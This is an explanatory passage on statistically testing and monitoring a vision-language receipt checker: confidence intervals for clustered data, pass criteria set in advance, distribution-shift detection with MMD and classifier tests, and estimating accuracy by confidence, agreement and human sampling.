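WildDoc's results suggest that a realistic ρ is roughly 0.5. On its chart questions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 66.5% on single photographs and 45.5% when all four photographs had to be answered correctly, which implies a ρ of about 0.5 under the beta-binomial, a common statistical model of clustered results. The design effect would then be 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, so the company's 1,000 photographs would give the same precision as 400 photographs of different receipts. At 90% accuracy, the interval would be ±2.9 points instead of ±1.9.

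Several questions about one page have the same effect. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the questions gave only about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test with about three questions per passage, the standard error grew by 10%. Because the effect varies between tests, the company has to measure it on its own data.

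The simplest remedy is to average the results for each receipt and treat the 250 averages as the sample. For a matched comparison, the company would subtract each receipt's scan result from the average of its four photograph results, then calculate the standard error of these differences. If receipts from the same restaurant chain tend to succeed or fail together, the company should group by chain instead. With few groups, the usual formulas understate the uncertainty. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 groups.

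Published intervals often don't account for some of these sources of error. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations were 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the correct interval is twice as wide as the published one.

Running the checker several times on the same image and averaging the results reduces the uncertainty that comes from random variation in its answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that averaging repeated answers cut the uncertainty of a paired comparison to between a quarter and a half of its original size. The gain would be smaller for a checker that nearly always gives the same answer to the same photograph. Repeats also can't make up for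 testing too few receipts.

### Pass criteria fixed in advance

The company should write down its pass criteria before it sees any final test results. Otherwise, if the score drops by 6 points, it will be tempted to decide that a 6-point drop is acceptable.

One criterion is the largest acceptable drop from scans to photographs. The upper end of the drop's interval, not just the measured drop, has to be below this limit. In the example, the measured drop is 5 points and the upper end is 6.8, so the checker would pass with a limit of 7 points and fail with a limit of 6.

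Finding no statistically significant drop isn't enough for a pass. With only 100 pairs and the same rates of loss and gain, the interval would run from about −1 to 11 points, which includes zero, so the drop wouldn't be significant. With that criterion, the company could pass almost any checker by testing it on very few receipts.

A good checker can also fail because the test is too small. Suppose the limit is a 5-point drop and the true drop is 3 points, because 5% of answers change from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. With 1,000 pairs, the upper end of the confidence interval would fall below the limit, and the checker would pass, only about two times in three. The company would need about 1,800 pairs to raise this to nine times in ten.

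The company also needs a minimum accuracy for the worst group, because good results on common receipts can hide bad results on rare ones. Suppose accuracy must be at least 85% in every group. A group of 400 receipts with 90% accuracy passes, because its confidence interval starts at about 87%. A group of 100 with the same accuracy fails, because its interval starts at about 84%.

The groups should be few and chosen in advance. If the company divided 1,000 receipts evenly among 20 phone models, and the checker was 90% accurate on all of them, the lowest of the 20 scores would average between 81% and 82%. The checker would seem to have a problem with that phone, even though the low score was due to chance.

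The third criterion is a limit on confident errors, which are wrong answers that the checker gives without expressing doubt or asking for another photograph. These matter most when a wrong answer leads directly to a payment. If the company finds no such errors in n independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. More exactly, to show that the rate is below a limit r, it needs at least

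n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

cases without a single error. That is 299 cases for a limit of 1% and, as Lonkar calculates, 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. A few errors don't rule out a pass if the limit is less strict. Three in 1,000, for example, give an upper limit of about 0.8%. Related receipts increase the number needed.

The company shouldn't combine the three criteria into one score. Lonkar proves that with any weighted average, a system can score higher while doing worse on the measure that matters most. An average is useful for ranking systems that have met every criterion.

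Lonkar also notes that several 95% limits don't jointly hold with 95% confidence, and suggests making each one stricter if they must all hold at once. The company can skip this adjustment if it approves only checkers that pass every criterion. A checker that truly exceeds the limit on confident errors can then be approved only if it passes that criterion by chance, and adding other criteria doesn't make this more likely. But each added criterion gives a good checker another chance to fail.

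If the checker fails, the company can improve it and test it again on new receipts. The result would be meaningless if the company relaxed the limit or adjusted the checker until it passed on the old receipts.

### Leaving out the hard photographs

Removing poor photographs from a test raises the score without improving the checker. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of two phone apps that detect skin disease with the same model. The app that rejects more photographs as low quality appears more accurate because many of the photographs it rejects are difficult cases.

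Suppose the expense checker is right on 95% of 800 clear photographs and 60% of 200 poor ones. Its overall accuracy is 88%. A filter that removes 150 of the poor photographs raises accuracy on the rest to 92.9%, but that figure leaves out the 15% of submissions that now get no answer.

The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected images and repeating the calculation with all of them counted as wrong. Here that gives 79%, because the checker is right on 790 of the original 1,000 images. This is a deliberate worst case, since the checker would have been right on some of the rejected images.

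The company can reasonably exclude photographs from the test if the live app rejects them by the same rule. It should then also test any second photographs employees send, and count the employees who give up. It should never exclude photographs because the checker failed on them. Lonkar adds that the results should include timeouts and unusable outputs, since an accurate checker doesn't help an employee whose claim gets no answer.

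### Official guidance on medical test data

The FDA's draft contains the most detailed official advice on these questions, though only for medical devices. It recommends keeping test data away from the developers and, in general, collecting it at different sites from the development data. According to the draft, data from a single site is generally not enough, and at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Testing at three hospitals can reveal a serious failure at one of them, but three is far too few to estimate how much accuracy varies between hospitals.

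Much of the advice applies directly to photographs. Manufacturers should describe the equipment and conditions used to capture the test images, and compare results across camera brands, sites and other groups. They should process test images only as the finished device would. The FDA also notes that phone apps for skin lesions may be sensitive to rotation, lighting and random noise, so repeated measurements of the same patient can be useful.

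The draft calls for setting success criteria, sample sizes and analysis plans before the study begins. The study's main analysis should use confidence intervals, account for multiple observations of the same patient, and compare the device with an alternative on the same cases. A manufacturer that makes a specific claim about a group needs enough patients in that group to support it. Otherwise, the FDA asks only for reasonable numbers, which is a weaker standard than a minimum that every group must meet.

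None of this is binding, and the January 2025 draft has not been finalized. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA has made finalizing it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year. Separate guidance covers changes a manufacturer plans in advance, such as model updates. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the 2024 version of this guidance sets expectations for the independence of test data, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA published final guidance on plans for such changes in August 2025.

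Official advice is less developed for vision-language systems that write reports. The measures listed in the 2025 draft suit yes-or-no results, risk groups and numerical scores better than free text. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes benchmark tests outside the clinic followed by confirmation in clinical use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and contains 26 questions. A hospital choosing a report-writing system now would have to set its own limits for invented findings and missed diseases.

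## Detecting a shift in use without correct answers

The final test covers only the kinds of photographs that employees had sent by then. New phones, app updates and new restaurants will change what the checker receives, and nobody supplies the correct answer for each new claim. The company can still detect a change by comparing new inputs with old ones, but it is harder to find out whether the change has made the checker less accurate.

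### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The company first needs a reference set, which should be a random sample of ordinary receipts and claims from a period when it had measured the checker's accuracy. The final test set is unsuitable because it contains extra handwritten receipts and false claims by design.

An encoder then turns each image and each claim into a vector. The company can use any suitable encoder, so it doesn't need the checker's own vectors, which a vendor may keep private. If it changes the encoder, it has to recompute the reference vectors, or every receipt will seem to have changed. Storing vectors or summaries can reduce the need to keep personal data. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a service with hundreds of millions of users that monitors structured descriptions of their queries instead of the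 queries themselves.

A two-sample test checks whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain. Tamang and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on the best test for data with many dimensions, but two methods are common.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

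Suppose the kernel scores two photographs 1 if they are both bright or both dark, and 0 otherwise. In the reference group, 90% of photographs are bright, so the average similarity is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. In the new group, 50% are bright, so the average is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The average similarity between the groups is also 0.50, so MMD² is 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. It would be zero if both groups had the same share of bright photographs. In practice, the kernel usually compares whole vectors and scores close pairs near 1 and distant pairs near 0.

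The classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to distinguish reference inputs from new ones, then measures its accuracy on inputs left out of training. If the groups are the same size and nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. In the example above, the best rule is to label bright photographs "reference" and dark ones "new", which is right 70% of the time. On 200 held-out photographs, that is 140 correct answers, compared with about 100 from guessing.

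MMD is rarely zero in a real sample, so the company needs a threshold. It can get one from a permutation test, which mixes the two groups, splits them at random many times and calculates MMD for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The test assumes that the inputs are interchangeable if nothing has changed. Ten photographs from one employee aren't independent, so the company should keep them together in each split.

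### False alarms over repeated checks

If the company tests the images, the claims and their pairing every week, it will run 156 tests a year. At the 5% level, it would get about eight false alarms even if nothing changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.03% for each. A permutation test with 1,000 random splits can't reach this threshold because its smallest possible p-value is about 0.1%, so the company would need at least 3,119 splits.

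A stricter threshold also misses more real changes, so the company may prefer a looser one and confirm each alarm on a second sample. It should check the threshold on several ordinary weeks, because December receipts differ from August receipts even when the checker works equally well on both.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) shows how many false alarms an unsuitable threshold can cause. The researchers tested five methods on a table of 137.5 million rows from the shopping company Trendyol, after changing some of the labels in known places. Three methods raised an alarm at 98% to 100% of the places where the researchers had changed nothing. For one of these methods, they attribute the false alarms to columns that work like identification numbers, whose values differ between any two periods. The expense company should likewise leave out upload dates and claim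 numbers.

A faster version of MMD did much better after Pullu and colleagues set its threshold on unchanged data. For the larger changes, it raised alarms at 80.4% of the changed places and 3.2% of the unchanged ones. The true false-alarm rate may be higher than 3.2%, because that figure includes some of the data used to set the threshold. When fewer than 0.6% of the labels had changed, neither of the two better methods was reliable.

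The number of inputs needed to detect a shift depends heavily on what fraction of them have changed. Pullu and colleagues also repeated an older experiment that added noise to small pictures. A test that compared each pixel separately typically detected the noise with 50 pictures if all were noisy, 200 if half were, and 10,000 if a tenth were. Those numbers won't apply to receipts, but a fault that affects one phone model could go undetected for a long time in a test of all phones together. Testing each common phone model separately would help, but it would require more tests and produce more false alarms.

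Comparing each week with the week before can reveal a sudden change but may miss a slow one, because the weekly differences are too small to detect. Comparing each week with a fixed reference lets small changes add up until a test can detect them.

### One strange photograph or a changed stream

Detecting a change in the stream is different from flagging a single unusual input. When the share of dark photographs rises from 10% to 50%, the stream has changed even though no individual photograph is unusual, because the reference group already contained dark ones. One photograph of a dog among 1,000 receipts hardly affects MMD, but the checker still shouldn't process it.

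The simplest detectors of unusual images use models such as CLIP, which scores how well an image fits a piece of text. They compare the image with descriptions of the expected classes and flag it if even the highest similarity is low, as *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) explains. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, add labels for things that don't belong. For the expense checker, the expected labels might be "receipt" and "invoice", and a multimodal model might propose "menu" and "bank card" as outliers. CLIP's similarities become probabilities across all the labels, and the score is

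Score = highest probability of an expected label − 0.25 × highest probability of an outlier label

The test used photographs of birds, cars, food and pets as the expected images, and landscapes, textures and other unrelated images as outliers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the expected images, the method with extra labels wrongly accepted 1.43% of the outliers on average. A simpler method that uses only the expected labels accepted 1.59%, and did better on pets. The extra labels therefore helped little, at least on outliers this easy to detect.

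Even a good detector can produce mostly false flags if unusual images are rare. Suppose 10 of the company's 1,000 weekly photographs aren't receipts. A detector with the same threshold flags all 10, along with about 50 ordinary receipts, so only one flag in six is right.

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) built *OODBench* to test what happens when image and text fit poorly. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an everyday or driving scene contains a given object. They used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to find objects that these models matched poorly with the pictures containing them, perhaps because the object was in the background or had an odd shape. The table gives the accuracy of four of the ten models tested, all of them now old.

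| Model | Ordinary items | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |

Lin and colleagues write that accuracy fell at each step for every model, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better on items both models flagged than on those only one flagged. They also treat the closed models' low scores as evidence that the items were outside the models' usual data, but the items could just be hard. The pictures come from ordinary public collections, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the effect of changing cameras. The results do suggest that a poor match score from one model can identify questions that other models will get wrong, which could help a company decide which cases to send to a person.

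### When only the pairing changes

In the upload fault from the first section, the app attaches claims to the wrong receipts. This changes only which claim goes with which receipt, so testing receipts and claims separately does not detect it.

In the earlier two-amount example, 43.50 and 48.50 are equally common on receipts and in claims. Before the fault, the receipt and claim match in 90% of pairs. After it, the pairing is random, so they match in half of the pairs by chance. The kernel for receipts gives 1 if two receipts show the same amount and 0 if not, and the kernel for claims compares two claims in the same way. To compare two pairs, the company multiplies these similarities, so the pairs count as similar only if their receipts show the same amount and their claims do too.

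| Inputs tested | Before the fault | After the fault | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | 50% show 48.50 | 50% show 48.50 | 0 |
| Claims | 50% say 48.50 | 50% say 48.50 | 0 |
| Pairs | 90% match | 50% match | 0.16 |

If the company added the similarities instead of multiplying them, the joint result would be the sum of the two separate ones, which is zero. The classifier test has the same weakness if it trains a linear classifier on the two vectors joined end to end, because such a classifier adds up separate contributions from the receipt and the claim. Its accuracy would stay at 50%, while a classifier that can compare the two amounts would reach 70%.

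Separate tests of images and texts are still useful because they show which input changed, whereas a joint test would also react to a change in the images alone, such as darker photographs. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) measured the shift in images, questions and both together on several sets of questions about pictures, and the combined shift was always the largest. The combined measure includes the changes in each input, so this result doesn't show that the pairing of images and questions had changed. An alarm from the joint test is the strongest evidence of a changed pairing when the separate tests find no shift.

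Pullu and colleagues tested this on tabular data rather than images and text. They used 20 artificial data streams in five families, in which the relation between the features and the label changed but the features themselves did not. Tests of one feature at a time missed the change in four families and detected it in the fifth only because of a quirk in how the data was generated. Four joint tests, including MMD, detected the change in all five families. Another test included the label but examined each column separately, and it missed the change in two families.

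Joint tests also fail if the vectors leave out the detail that matters. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that if a shift leaves the distribution of a measurement unchanged, a test based only on that measurement detects the shift no more often than it raises false alarms. A general encoder may give two restaurant receipts almost the same vector even if one shows 43.50 and the other 48.50, so a joint test on those vectors could miss the upload fault.

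A simpler measurement for the expense checker is the share of claims it answers with "doesn't match". If this share usually stays near 3% and suddenly rises to 95%, the company should look for a problem with the app before suspecting employees of making false claims. This works only if the checker uses the receipts. As a backup, the company can extract each total with OCR and use an ordinary program to compare it with the claim.

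*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a method that checks each pair of image and question before a model answers, classifying the image as related to the question, real but unrelated, or blank. It measures how strongly parts of the image match the question at successive layers of an image encoder, on the theory that the match becomes stronger and more localized when the two belong together. The evaluation covers 14 models and 19,004 records in ten areas, including documents. This method could stop the checker from answering about a photograph of a dog. It would be less likely to stop a dinner claim submitted with someone else's dinner receipt, because that receipt is still related to the question.

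### A bound on the loss

Oh and colleagues, whose February 2025 study came up in the first section, tried to connect the size of a shift to the damage it does. They define effective mutual information (EMI) as

EMI = information the inputs give about the model's answer − information they give about the correct answer

The subtraction allows for some sets of questions having more varied answers than others. For the simpler case, Oh and colleagues prove a limit on how far EMI can fall:

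Fall in EMI ≤ H × (√D_image + √D_text) + 8 × Δ^(1/4)

D_image and D_text measure how much the distributions of images and texts have changed, and each is zero if its distribution is the same. H is larger when the answers are more uncertain. Δ accounts for the difference between the overall mix of the model's answers and the overall mix of correct answers, before and after the shift.

They tested 61 shifts on each of four LLaVA models. In 34, they added blur or frost to the images, typos or replaced words to the questions, or both. In the other 27, they used less familiar images, questions in six other languages, or both. EMI broadly followed GPT-4's judgements of the answers, with rank correlations from 0.46 to 0.79. The correlation between the estimated fall in EMI and its limit was 0.75 for the 34 artificial shifts and 0.57 for the other 27. This supports a general link between larger shifts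 and larger losses, but it isn't precise enough for a company to predict how many more claims its checker will get wrong.

The simple bound assumes that the relation between images and texts hasn't changed. Oh and colleagues also proved a general bound with extra terms for changes in that relation, but tested only the simple one. Leaving out Δ makes the bound usable without correct answers, and they found moderate correlations when they tried this. In the upload fault, D_image and D_text are both zero, so this version would detect no shift.

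Like synergy, EMI doesn't show whether the answers are right. A checker that always gives the opposite of the correct answer has an EMI of zero, the same as a perfect checker. The proof that links EMI to answer quality relies on the model's answers already being close to the correct ones, and a company whose inputs have just changed can't assume they are.

### The same alarm for harmless and harmful shifts

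When Cui and colleagues photographed pages at an angle, Gemini 3 Pro scored less than a point lower than on scans, while DeepSeek-OCR 2 scored 28 points lower. Because both models received the same images, a test that uses a separate encoder to compare the photographs with the scans would give the same result for both.

Guan and Zhou (2026) found this with real alarms in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*. They used PathGen-CLIP, a model that matches microscope images with descriptions of tumour or normal tissue. Three hospitals with one type of scanner supplied the reference images, and two hospitals with other scanners supplied the new images. Each shift score is a multiple of the score for ordinary samples from the reference hospitals.

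| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | about 25 times | about 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far the new images are from the reference average, relative to the usual variation. Of the two hospitals, the distance was larger for the one where the model did slightly better. The classifier two-sample test also easily distinguished both hospitals' images from the reference images.

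The multiples may exaggerate how unusual the new hospitals were. Guan and Zhou drew their ordinary samples from the same images that served as the reference, so the baseline includes only sampling variation. New images from the same three hospitals a month later would probably have differed more from the reference, so a company should calculate its baseline from data collected in separate weeks.

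When a general alarm goes off, the expense company should investigate, and monitors for specific problems can narrow the search. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for monitoring toxic-text detectors, combines a general measure with several tied to particular harms. The company could track text height in pixels, the amount of blur and the share of photographs on which OCR finds no total.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence or agreement

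Guan and Zhou's confidence measure is twice the average distance of the model's probabilities from 0.5, so it ranges from 0, when every probability is 0.5, to 1, when every probability is 0 or 1. The measure fell where the model got worse and rose where the model got better, which made it more useful than the shift scores in this study. However, the study has only two new hospitals, and the 20 batches from each add little evidence by agreeing. They contain more images in total than the hospital supplied, so they must share images. A fall of 0.05 in confidence also doesn't directly estimate the fall in AUC.

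The company can estimate accuracy from confidence by using a set of photographs with known answers. Suppose the checker is right on 90% of these, and 90% have a confidence above 0.80. If 84% of next month's photographs are above 0.80, the estimated accuracy for that month is 84%. Another method uses the average confidence as the estimate, which works if answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Both methods assume that the shift doesn't change how confidence relates to correctness.

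That relation can fail in either direction. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) reports that CLIP can stay accurate or even improve on shifted images while an existing method estimates its uncertainty much less well. This could cause a false alarm, but confident mistakes are more dangerous. If blur leads the checker to misread 43.50 as 48.50, a more likely value, with 95% confidence, the error contributes to a high estimate of accuracy.

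The published tests are weak evidence about written answers. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses yes-or-no questions about corrupted and restyled images, and *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses image labels. A transcription can be wrong in many more ways and still sound plausible.

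Agreement between models is another possible signal. Suppose two checkers process the same 1,000 claims and disagree on 80. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one checker is wrong each time they disagree, so

Average error rate = share of disagreements / 2 + share that both get wrong

The disagreements alone imply an average error rate of 4%. If the checkers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only about 0.2% of claims, and the estimate rises to 4.2%. But if the same blurred digits mislead both checkers on another 60 claims, the true average is 10%, and their answers don't reveal those 60 errors. Half the disagreement rate is therefore a minimum for the average error rate, and models with similar training may share many mistakes.

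Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that estimates of a model's performance based only on its own outputs become less reliable under shift, because the shift amplifies the model's biases. Their method combines the model's predictions with those of a broader foundation model, giving more weight to the more confident one, and measures how closely the original model agrees with the combined predictions. They report better estimates than earlier methods across several datasets. The method depends on the foundation model making different mistakes from the original model. Because the combined predictions include the original model's own, its confident errors can also raise its estimated accuracy.

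### Labelling a random sample

The company therefore has to check some answers by hand. Suppose it reviews 100 randomly chosen claims each week and investigates if the checker got 10 or more wrong. If the checker is right 95% of the time, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If accuracy falls to 85%, the sample will trigger one in about 94% of weeks. Smaller drops in accuracy take longer to detect, but the company can combine results from several weeks to find them.

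The person verifying the checker's answer shouldn't see it first, and should use the paper receipt or the bank record where possible, because someone who reads the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake. Bank records that arrive later can provide more correct answers with little extra work, but they leave out cash payments, so they can't replace the random sample.

Doubtful cases should go to staff as well. These include photographs with a low confidence score, claims on which two models disagree, and images that don't look like receipts. But their error rate doesn't represent the rest:

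| Claims | Number | Checked by staff | Errors found | Estimated errors in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as doubtful | 100 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 90 at random | 2 | 20 |

In this invented week, the checker's error rate is 30% among flagged claims and about 5% overall. Staff correct the 32 errors they find, but about 18 remain among the unflagged claims nobody checked. That number is very uncertain, since two errors in a sample of 90 are compatible with anything from about 2 to 70 errors in the group of 900. The company should combine several weeks of data before it decides that the unflagged claims are safe.

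After an alarm, staff should look at recent receipts and claims side by side, because a wrong pairing or a new app screen may be obvious to a person. If the pairing is wrong, the company should stop automatic decisions, fix the app and process the affected claims again. If the photographs have changed, the company should label a larger sample of them and scan the paper originals where it can. It should then repeat the matched comparison and the controls that remove or change one input.

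The company should add the new photographs to the reference set only after the checker passes testing on them. If it adds them earlier, the alarm will stop even if the checker is still getting those receipts wrong.
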